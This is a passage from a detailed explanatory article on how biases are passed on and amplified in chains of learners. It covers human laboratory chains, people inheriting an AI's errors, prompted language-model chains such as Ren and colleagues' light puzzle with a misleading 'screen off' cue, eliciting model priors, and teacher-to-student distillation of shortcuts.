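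In the two-hypothesis example, $D^2$ is 0.36. For C to survive with 90% probability in every round, the formula gives 44 examples in the first round, 95 in the hundredth and 146 in the ten-thousandth. These numbers are sufficient but may be more than necessary. When hypotheses vary continuously, small errors are harder to rule out, and in one such model Chazelle and Wang needed the number of examples to grow roughly in proportion to $t$. When learners picked their teachers at random, the growth was again roughly logarithmic.

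The distance $D$ also depends on the size of the minority group. If the two rules agree on 95% of inputs and producers make mistakes 5% of the time, $D^2$ falls to about 0.056, and the number of examples required rises to 282 in the first round and 613 in the hundredth. If the rules agree on every input, $D$ is zero and no number of examples is enough.

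## Chains of human learners

According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, researchers moved from simulated chains to chains of people to find out whether human biases resemble those in the models, and whether a chain changes on a sensible timescale outside a computer. In a laboratory chain, each participant's answers become the next participant's training data, and clear changes can appear within ten participants.

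### Straight lines

In 2007, psychologists tested the prediction that a chain ends up reflecting its learners' biases, whatever data the first learner saw. They recruited 288 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and used a slider to set the height of a second bar. A third bar then showed the correct height. The students were in effect learning a function from widths to heights, both of which ran from 1 to 100. After 50 of these trials, they set heights for 50 widths, half of them new, without feedback. The next student in the chain was shown those heights as the correct answers. The students never met, and they didn't know that anyone would learn from them.

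The experiment had 32 chains of nine students, eight chains for each starting function:

- a rising line, with height equal to width
- a falling line, with height equal to 101 minus width
- a U-shaped curve
- random pairs of widths and heights

Earlier research had shown that people tend to guess a rising line at first and learn it fastest, so the experimenters knew which bias to expect.

In 28 of the 32 chains, the students settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of these chains had started with a rising line, so the more informative result is that 20 of the other 24 moved to one. Three chains ended on a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth student.

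The chains that started from the falling line are the most surprising. A falling line is a simple rule, and 50 accurate examples clearly distinguish it from a rising one, so by the switching condition an ideal learner would almost always keep it. All eight chains reproduced it for at least one generation, but only two ended on it. The students saw each pair only once and their answers were imprecise, which probably weakened the evidence enough for their preference to outweigh it.

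The result doesn't show how strong that preference was, because learners who always choose the most probable function could produce the same result with only a weak preference. The endpoint also depends on the learners, so a chain of neural networks given the same bars might settle on a different function.

### Artificial languages

Two experiments from 2008 used the same design with invented words. Participants learned names for about half of 27 moving, coloured shapes and were then asked to name all of them. Across each chain of ten participants, the languages became easier to learn, mainly because they lost words. In one chain, a single word came to mean every shape that moved sideways.

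In the second experiment, the researchers checked each participant's answers before passing them on. If a word had several meanings, they kept only one of its pictures in the next participant's training data, without the participants' knowledge. The languages kept more distinct words than in the first experiment, and these words developed reusable parts for colour, shape and movement.

The researchers did this filtering by hand. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, used communication instead. A word that covers several pictures is easy to learn, but a partner can't tell from it which picture the speaker means. They explain linguistic structure as a trade-off between *compressibility*, which learning favours, and *expressivity*, which communication favours. Learning alone leads to a few ambiguous words,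 while communication alone can work with an arbitrary list of names, as long as the speakers remember it.

According to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, better alternatives tend to replace words that don't serve people's recurring needs outside the laboratory. This is the human counterpart of Ren and colleagues' interaction phase. Learning favours the simplest language that distinguishes all the pictures, which is one built from parts.

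Communication filters out only errors that cause misunderstandings. If every round object in a game were red, a word for "red" would work as well as a word for "round", so the players would have no reason to correct it.

Kirby and colleagues argued that structure emerges only when new generations learn the language. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) found that structure emerged within a single generation, in groups of four people who took turns talking in pairs. Keeping track of several partners' habits may favour a simpler system, so the pressure to simplify need not come from new learners.

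### When learners have different biases

The convergence theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, which is rarely true of people. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of samplers that learn how often a grammatical rule applies. Each learner hears ten sentences and produces ten for the next. One type of learner expects the rule in 67% of sentences but holds this belief weakly, as if it had heard only three sentences before. The other type expects it in 9% of sentences and holds this belief more strongly, as if it had heard eleven.

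If weakly and strongly biased learners both hear the rule in five of ten sentences, the weakly biased learners will use it about 54% of the time and the strongly biased ones about 29%. In a chain with equal numbers of each, the average prior is 38%, but use of the rule settles at 27%. The weakly biased learners end up using the rule 36% of the time, far below their prior expectation of 67%, while the strongly biased ones move only from 9% to 17.5%.

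A small minority of biased learners can be enough to spread a rule through a chain. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule. Samplers ended up following it almost 80% of the time, and maximisers almost always did. Passing on more data increased the influence of the strongly biased learners, because the others followed the extra data more readily.

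But strong biases don't always shift the average. Navarro and colleagues tried six kinds of population in which biases varied continuously, and the average moved substantially in only one. In that population, the extreme views lay mostly on one side, and the people who held them were also the most confident. In the other five, the learners became more alike but the average hardly changed.

Navarro's team also asked 196 Americans and 124 students at an Australian university who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election. Each participant chose from four names after hearing a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. About 60% of the Americans took the friend's advice. The Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull, the sitting prime minister, whatever the friend said.

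The researchers then built chains from these answers by computer, using each answer as the advice for the next person. In an all-American chain, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, with 42% of responses. When Australians made up just 10–20% of the chain, Turnbull became the most common answer. The participants did not answer in a live chain, but the order of collection shouldn't matter because each answer depended only on the advice.

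The strongly biased learners improved the chain here because they knew more about the subject, but they could equally have spread a mistake. The all-American chain also shows that an endpoint can be misleading even when all the learners share a nationality. A separate group of 38 Americans, asked directly, gave Brown only a 23% chance.

For trained models, differences in bias probably matter most when text passes between models from different developers. If one developer starts from the same base model in every round, the learners are much more alike than people are.

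### Keeping an AI's error after the AI is gone

People also learn from AI systems, and developers train AI systems on people's answers, so a chain can alternate between the two. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied the step from machine to person. Participants looked at images of fictitious tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each showed a disease. The correct answer depended on which colour of cell was more common. Some participants saw a simulated AI's verdict above each sample. The verdict was correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light.

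The AI's verdict is a planted cue that agrees with the right answer 83% of the time. The participants knew the core feature, because the instructions stated it and they had practised using it. Even so, in the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI got 2.21 of the ten critical samples wrong on average, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The averages differed by 0.59 standard deviations ($d = 0.59$), a medium effect by convention.

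In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online judged 25 more samples without the AI. Those who had used it earlier still got 18% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 5% for the others. They also classified more of the evenly split samples in the direction of the AI's error (on average 2.91 out of five, compared with 2.15; $d = 0.37$), although the AI had never classified such a sample. They may have learned a shifted boundary between healthy and diseased tissue. Habit could also explain part of this, because the AI had given the same label to 40 of the 60 samples.

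The third experiment, with 197 people, tested whether practising alone first would protect them. It did not. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was switched on. About four in five participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

The same researchers later replicated the effect in a preregistered experiment with 243 people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives percentage error rates on the critical samples.

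| Experiment | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35 | 18 | 5 |
| 2023, third | 37 | 33 | 7 |
| 2026, no warning | 35 | 24 | 6 |
| 2026, with warning | 32 | 15 | 6 |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, because after the AI was removed, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weak evidence that the warning works. An earlier experiment with 198 people gives stronger evidence, since the same warning cut the error rate after the AI was removed from about 28% to about 14%.

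The 2026 online experiments took about 14 minutes, so they can't show whether people keep making the error for days or weeks. The participants were also not physicians. The experiments are only loosely comparable to distillation, because these people knew the correct rule and could check the AI against it. A student model usually has only its teacher's outputs, so the human error rates don't predict how much of the teacher's error it would inherit.

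### From people to a network and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also included the step from people to machine. The experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the main one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A convolutional network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that answer for 65% of new groups.

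The researchers traced this amplification to noise in the labels. When they trained the network on accurate labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every group sad. The faces then carried no information about the labels, so always answering "sad" was the best way to predict them. The network behaved like a maximiser whose data do not settle the answer. This part of the study is direct evidence about a trained model, though the model was small.

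Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers ($d = 0.84$), rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they were learning the bias.

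A chain of only people didn't amplify the bias. A second group, who had studied the first group's answers, said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, showed no significant increase over their own baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a machine, because the network's answers were also more biased than the human ones. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who saw human answers labelled as an AI's reached 54.6%. Both the answers and people's beliefs about their source seem to matter.

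People can become more accurate in the same way. In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points ($d = 0.28$). An accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points ($d = 0.32$). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size.

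A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, with the share rising from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate ($d = 0.46$), and a follow-up by the same researchers replicated the finding.

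Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They didn't train a second network on the answers of the people who had learned from the first, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade in later rounds.

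## Chains of prompted language models given a misleading cue

Prompted language models make longer chains practical because each model learns from examples in its prompt and writes examples for the next, so nobody has to recruit people or train a network. Ren and colleagues used such chains to test Proposition 1, their claim that a chain of maximisers ends at the hypothesis with the highest prior.

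### The light task

The main task, ACRE, is a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. A rule gives each of five objects, A to E, the status "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Any group that includes an "on" object turns the light on. If every object in the group is "off", the light stays off. For any other group, the answer is "undetermined".

In each round, a model reads some examples, states a rule that explains them and writes new examples that follow it. The new examples go into the prompt for the next round. Ren's team ran the task on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B.

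The models state their rules in a fixed format, so the probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities a model gives to the rule's word ("on", "off" or "und") in each of the five positions. The probability was spread over many rules at first, but after several rounds nearly all of it was on one. This happened faster at a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

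### One round with three examples

Suppose the first model sees these examples:

- B and D: on
- B and C: undetermined
- B, D and E: on

The second example shows that neither B nor C is "on", so D must have turned on the light in the first. The third example reveals nothing about E, because D turns on the light anyway, and A doesn't appear at all. This leaves 27 of the 243 rules, and E is "off" in nine of them.

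Ren and colleagues renamed E "screen" and added "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the prompt. This sentence is about tidying up and has nothing to do with the light, but it puts "off" close to "screen". Suppose the model therefore chooses the rule in which D is "on", the screen is "off" and the rest are undetermined, and then writes four examples.

One possible example is "screen: off". It would settle the question for the next model, whose prompt wouldn't show that the label began as a guess. Most other examples would leave the question open. "D and screen: on" fits any status of the screen, and "A and screen: undetermined" rules out only "on". Of the 28 groups of objects that the original examples didn't use, only the screen by itself distinguishes "off" from "undetermined". If the model picked its four groups at random from these 28, the screen by itself would be among them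 one time in seven. The question will therefore often still be open for the next model, and by the switching condition even a slight preference then determines the answer.

### How wording and position set the strength of the bias

Ren's team measured the bias on these three examples. When the last object was called E, GPT-3.5 gave "undetermined" a probability of 82%, "on" 12% and "off" 6%. Renaming it "screen" made "on" the most likely answer, perhaps because screens are usually on during experiments. Adding the sentence after the examples moved the model towards "off", and putting it before them had a much stronger effect.

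"Close the screen" had a weaker effect than "turn off the screen" because it doesn't contain the word "off". When the examples mentioned a "Sony screen" and the sentence mentioned only a "screen", the model kept its preference for "on" unless the sentence came first. In another variant, the object was called John and the sentence was "John will turn off the screen after the experiment". This slightly raised the probability that John was "off", even though the sentence says John turns off the screen. The model seems to have responded more to which words appeared together than to what the sentence meant.

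From such variants, the researchers built six levels of bias:

| Level | Added sentence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Turn off the screen after the experiment | Before and after the examples |
| High | Turn off the screen after the experiment | Before |
| Medium | Turn off the screen of the monitor after the experiment | Before |
| Mild | John will turn off the screen after the experiment | Before |
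| Low | Close the screen after the experiment | Before |
| Very low | Close the screen after the experiment | After |

Ren and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, but the examples contain no correlation between the screen and "off". The sentence works like a change to the prior. A cue planted as in the Waterbirds experiments would have to be in the examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) tested such a cue in a single round and found that language models can learn to rely on text length from the examples in their prompts.

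### The cue against the data

The experimenters then varied the rule that generated the first examples. One object was "on" in the "weak evidence" condition, and three or four were "on" in the "strong evidence" condition. The correct status of the screen was "undetermined" in both conditions.

With weak evidence, chains at five of the six bias levels ended near certainty that the screen was "off", and those with a stronger bias generally got there sooner. With strong evidence, the bias usually grew less. Ren and colleagues conclude that the prior and the likelihood compete, as Bayes' rule predicts.

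The result is real, but "strong evidence" is a questionable name for the second condition. If the other four objects are all "on", 15 of the 16 groups that include the screen turn on the light whatever the screen's status. An ideal learner would therefore learn less about the screen from these examples than from those in the weak condition. The strong condition does have many examples in which the word "screen" appears next to the answer "on", and Ren's team suggest that this is what held back the bias towards "off". If so, the models were following a second misleading association, this one an actual spurious correlation in the data, rather than weighing evidence about the screen. The curves for these runs plot only the probability of "off", so they don't show whether the chains moved to "undetermined", which was right, or to "on".

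### Self-checking and an external checker

In another set of runs, Ren and colleagues added a filtering step. Each chain started from eight examples that two rules could explain. The rules were identical except that the screen was "off" in one and "on" or "undetermined" in the other. They made the "screen off" rule the target.

They compared three procedures. In the first, nobody checked the rules. In the second, the model itself had to check whether its rule explained the original examples and revise it if it didn't. In the third, a short program applied the rule to the original examples and gave the model a list of the wrong predictions with the correct answers. The table describes the rule at the end of the chain.

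| Model | Check | Original examples explained (of 8) | Screen "off" | All 8 explained and screen "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | None | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Self-check | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | External | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | None | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Self-check | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | External | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
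| | Self-check | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | External | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| | External | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

The external checker gave the best results for every model, on both accuracy and reaching the target. Self-checking also made the rules more accurate but helped less with the target, and Claude 3 Haiku reached the target less often with self-checking (15%) than without any check (30%). All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 chains per cell, so that drop may be just three chains.

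In the last column, amplifying the bias counts as a success, because Ren's team wanted to show that a chain can strengthen a useful bias. But the original examples fit both rules, so the models would have received the same prompts if the other rule had been the target. With the external checker, the final rule had the screen "off" in 80%, 100% and 90% of chains for the two versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the other rule had been the target, all of those chains would have been wrong about the screen, and the checker would still have passed any of their rules that got the eight examples right.

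Mixtral hardly followed the cue, if at all. It chose "off" as the screen's status in only 20% to 30% of the chains. At least two statuses fitted the examples, and choosing among them at random would have given "off" in a third to a half of the chains. The researchers left out Mixtral's self-checking runs because it broke the instructions too often, and its trouble following instructions may also explain why it ignored the cue. The comparison has no runs without the cue, so it's unclear how much of the other models' preference for "off" came from the cue.

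Without a check, the final rules got between a fifth and two-fifths of the original examples wrong. A Bayesian learner that trusted its examples would never choose such a rule. These models were making reasoning errors as well as following a preference, and the errors became examples for later rounds.

### A cue that stays in the prompt

The misleading sentence appeared with the examples in every round. This is a reasonable way to test Proposition 1, which assumes that all learners have the same prior, because Ren and colleagues count the instructions as part of the prior. It doesn't test whether the bias would persist once the sentence was removed. Testing that would require showing a second model only the examples the first one wrote.

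The chains also kept the whole conversation in the prompt, including the original examples, all the earlier rules and presumably every earlier copy of the sentence. The probability of "off" might have risen because the model was learning from its own examples, as the theory predicts, because the sentence now appeared five times instead of once, or because the model was repeating its previous answer. A control that repeated the sentence without adding new examples could separate these explanations.

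Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoided the problem of memory by showing each model in a chain only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran 100 chains of 50 steps for each instruction on each of six models and measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the texts.

To find where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. If the line has slope $s$ and intercept $I$, repeating the process leads to $I/(1-s)$, which they call an *attractor*, with strength $1-|s|$. A slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.4 give an attractor at 0.5 with a strength of 0.8, so the starting text makes little difference.

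Attraction was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. This agrees with the theory that a prior matters most when the data leave more than one choice open. Results from a single step could also be misleading. When the models had to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but more toxic by the ninth. The straight line is too simple in some cases, because it can have only one attractor and the positivity of the Llama models' texts split into two clusters.

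Perez's team object to speaking of a model's "priors", and their method doesn't need the term. But they too repeated the same instruction at every step, which could explain some of the attraction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) addresses this possibility by comparing three instructions in a telephone game with GPT-3.5. One of them leaves out all demands for accuracy and only instructs the model to relay the message.

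### Would newer models behave the same way?

The screen experiment used only models from 2023 and early 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication with current models. Later work on similar puzzles gives some idea of what a replication would find.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), agents put objects on a detector one at a time and watched whether it switched on. When any one of the right objects could switch it on, as in Ren's task, every agent identified the rule in every run. However, these agents could run their own tests, and nobody was misleading them. Newer models may also have been trained on ACRE, because *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training tasks for language models, includes a version of it with the same three answers.

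In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared language models' stated beliefs with the correct Bayesian answer. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Models that reasoned first calculated the posterior exactly in simpler cases, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists.

Current models would therefore probably make far fewer errors on the eight original examples. They might also recognise that the sentence about the screen is irrelevant. But better calculation can't determine whether the screen matters when the examples fit both rules, so the result depends on whether the sentence still affects the model's prior.

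### Acronyms and common words

Ren and colleagues ran a second experiment with no misleading sentence and no stated rule. They showed a language model 20 acronyms with the words they stood for, such as STRUBLE for "subzero, tequila, reaping, uncouth, bluster, loaning, earthen", and asked for 20 more that followed the pattern. The new acronyms became the examples for the next round. An acronym counted as easy if it was among the 60,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English. Language models tend to favour frequent words, so the researchers expected easy acronyms to replace the others.

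The table gives the percentage of easy acronyms after six rounds.

| Models | Start at 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 44 | 94 | 93 | 98 | 96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 34 | 68 | 95 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku together | 36 | 58 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

The share of easy acronyms increased in all 15 cases. The increase was gradual from round to round, so the examples were influencing the models, which weren't just producing the same favourite words each time. Here the bias came from the models themselves, and it grew even in chains that mixed two companies' models, which presumably had somewhat different priors.

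By Proposition 1, the starting examples should eventually stop mattering, but after six rounds they still mattered a lot, especially for Claude 3 Haiku. Ren's team interpret this as slow convergence. Some chains might instead have stayed at a mixture of easy and hard acronyms, and six rounds are too few to rule that out.

The researchers also pooled all the acronyms from earlier rounds and used filters to select which ones to show in the next round. When the filter let through only hard acronyms, the final share of easy ones was between 0% and 11% in the runs with Claude 3 Haiku, alone or together with GPT-3.5. With the same filter, the final share in the main experiment averaged 35%. The researchers describe this as lower than at the start, but the starting shares averaged 30%, so the filter prevented most of the growth without reversing it.

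This is a preference rather than a shortcut, since an acronym that spells a common word isn't wrong, and many people would consider it better. The experiment is still the closer of the two to ordinary practice, where developers ask a model for more examples like the ones they have and may not notice which kind of example is disappearing.

### Reading off a model's prior

If a chain of samplers always ends at the prior, researchers can run a chain to find a model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question.

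In one task, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and gave it to GPT-4 in a fresh prompt. After about two rounds, the predictions had settled into a stable distribution, which Zhu and Griffiths take to be the model's prior for male lifespans. Only one number passed from round to round, so these chains don't have the memory problem of the screen experiment.

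The results mostly resembled those of earlier chains of people, although the researchers had to compare them by eye from published graphs. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of Egyptian pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who overestimate them. The method also produced answers to questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid when asked directly. GPT-4's median date for superhuman AI was 2042.

A prior recovered from a chain should also predict what the model does outside it. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Bayesian predictions from the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's separate judgments at 0.86 for switching on and 0.79 for switching off. A flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally plausible, gave 0.85 and 0.72, and its average error for switching off was slightly smaller. The chains had recovered some real information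 about the model, but it barely improved the predictions for switching on.

The method has two further weaknesses. First, *PriorProbe* (2026) points out that the experimenter decides how a hypothesis generates data, and the learner may assume a different process. If GPT-4 assumed that people usually ask about old men, for example, the chain would settle on a distribution other than GPT-4's prior. Second, the method assumes that the model is a sampler, which may not be true.

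In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) avoid both by not using a chain. They ask questions that contain no evidence for any answer and read the prior from the probability the model gives each option. In one test, they asked small models to guess how far a code had shifted the letters of the alphabet, but the "coded" text was random. An unbiased model would give all 26 shifts equal probability. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one of them, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three.

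The tests also used questions about social groups that lacked the information needed to answer them. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it rarely answered "unknown" and guessed both with and against the stereotype. On religion, it mostly answered "unknown", and its few guesses tended to follow the stereotype. In these tests, the inferred prior is little more than the model's average answer, and the method has not yet been shown to separate prior from evidence when a prompt contains both.

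### Do language models sample or maximise?

In Zhu and Griffiths's coin task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then used this prediction as the coin's bias for the next ten flips. The final predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads, consistent with a prior that most coins always land the same way. Cui and Yu suggested that this might be a "false prior", which a chain of maximisers can produce by chance. They repeated the task with six other models from different starting points.

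GPT-4o mini behaved like the maximiser Cui and Yu had described. Its chains ended at 100% heads about as often as their starting points predicted. GPT-4o almost always ended at 100%, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other extreme. Gemma 2 2B did the opposite. The chains of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same distribution from every starting point, which Cui and Yu take as a sign of sampling. On the lifespan task, every model's chains ended in the same distribution regardless of starting point.

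In their test, dependence on the starting point rules out sampling, but a model whose chains end in the same distribution wherever they start could still be choosing deterministically. The maximisers in the two-hypothesis example, for instance, settled at the same share from any start. Similarly, a model could estimate the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads in ten flips and dividing by twelve. This rule uses no randomness, but its chains would end up spread around 50%, much like those of the two Claude models.

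More direct tests ask models to pick answers at random with given probabilities. Most do this badly:

- *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that ten of eleven models failed every test when they had to produce each value in a separate conversation. Asked for coat colours in equal proportions, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.
- In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model put at least 97.6% of its probability on the most likely answer, even when the instructions gave that answer a share of 40%. Stating the desired shares made the model more one-sided.

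Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. A temperature of $T$ raises the probability of each option to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so $1/T$ plays the same role as the exponent $r$ in Smith and Kirby's learners. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 82%, 12% and 6% become 97%, 2% and 1%, which may be why Ren's chains converged faster at low temperatures. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, but as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, they can't change the order of the options. If a wrong answer was the most likely option, it still will be. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models are much more reliable at converting values from one distribution to another than at sampling, so a developer who needs truly random samples could supply the random numbers from outside.

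Drawing from a stated distribution differs from drawing a rule from an unstated posterior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the latter. It found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips of a biased coin, and that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updating. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias, which suggests that a misleading sentence loses much of its influence once the examples make the answer clear.

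Filbry and colleagues' finding that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning is less favourable, but their tasks were harder than coin flips. Whether a model samples probably depends on the task, even for a single model. GPT-4o mini passed Cui and Yu's test for sampling on lifespans but failed it on coins. To find out whether a chain would exaggerate a model's bias or merely reproduce it, a developer would have to test the model on the task in question.

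## Experiments that pass a bias from one model to another

A bias can become part of a new model's weights when a developer trains the model on an older model's outputs instead of showing it those outputs in a prompt. A single round of this training is easier to study than a whole chain, because researchers can test the older model (the teacher) and the new model (the student) separately.

### How a student can acquire a shortcut

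In distillation, the teacher usually gives a probability for every label, and the student learns to match these probabilities. It may also learn from the dataset's own labels. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}^{(\tau)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ measures the student's error on the dataset's labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. With $\alpha = 1$, the student learns only from the teacher. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both models' probabilities. Lee and Lee used $\tau = 4$, which turns a teacher's probability of 98% into 73% and makes differences in its confidence easier to learn from.

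The teacher's answers can reflect the shortcut. If the teacher relies on the background and labels a duck on grass as a landbird, the student trains on that label as if it were correct.

The shortcut can also come from the *transfer data*, the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. If every waterbird in these data is on water and every landbird is on land, the student can match the labels by using either the bird or the background, and its inductive bias determines which it learns to use. The teacher's probabilities may help a little. If the teacher assigns "waterbird" a probability of 95% for one duck and 70% for another on the same lake, the background can't explain the difference.

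Both sources of bias can act together. When the transfer data contain a few examples where the cue points to the wrong label, a biased teacher mislabels some of them, which removes evidence that the cue is unreliable.

A student may pick up a shortcut from the transfer data instead of inheriting it from the teacher. Experiments with debiased teachers help to separate the two cases, because these teachers don't have the shortcut to pass on.

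### Debiased teachers and biased students

Lee and Lee trained large networks with Group DRO, then distilled them into smaller ones on the original, skewed training sets. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 for images and BERT into DistilBERT for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
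| Student without a teacher, ordinary training | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student without a teacher, Group DRO | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Student, teacher and dataset labels (α = 0.5) | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher only (α = 1) | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Student, DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Students that learned from both the teacher and the dataset's labels were more biased than their teachers, by 23 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA. They still did better than the same networks after ordinary training, so some of the teachers' debiasing had transferred to them.

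Leaving out the dataset's labels reduced the loss to about six points on both image datasets, which is surprising because those labels are mostly correct. The reason may be that training on fixed labels keeps rewarding higher confidence, which Puli and colleagues linked to shortcuts, whereas a teacher's probabilities set a limited target for each example.

The results for MNLI are harder to interpret. When the student learned only from the teacher, its worst-group accuracy was 28 points below the teacher's, but its average accuracy was also 23 points lower. Much of the drop in worst-group accuracy may be because the student hadn't learned the task well.

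Lee and Lee's own method, DeTT, copies the teacher's last layer into the student and trains the student's other layers to reproduce the features the teacher feeds into that layer. It also gives 50 times the usual weight to training examples that an ordinary model gets wrong. Without this weighting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 71.4%, so a debiased last layer doesn't protect a student that learned its features from skewed data. Adding the weighting to teacher-only distillation, with no copied layer, gave 86.3%, almost as high as DeTT's accuracy.

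In another experiment, Lee and Lee kept the Waterbirds teacher and the copied layer but trained the student's features on ImageNet photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.1% without any extra weights. Since the teacher was the same, the improvement must have come from the transfer data. On CelebA, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because ImageNet photographs are a poor substitute for portraits.

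### Do students keep a teacher's debiasing?

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and QQP, a dataset of question pairs in which shared words are a misleading sign that two questions mean the same thing. They took four families of networks in five sizes each, trained them normally or with one of eight debiasing methods, and distilled them into students of the same size or smaller.

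On average, students were 5.1 points less accurate than their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points less accurate on tests that break the correlation. For images, these tests were the worst group, and for text they were specially built sets such as HANS. (The paper also gives a 12.7-point difference in the gap between the two kinds of test, which is slightly more than the other two figures allow.)

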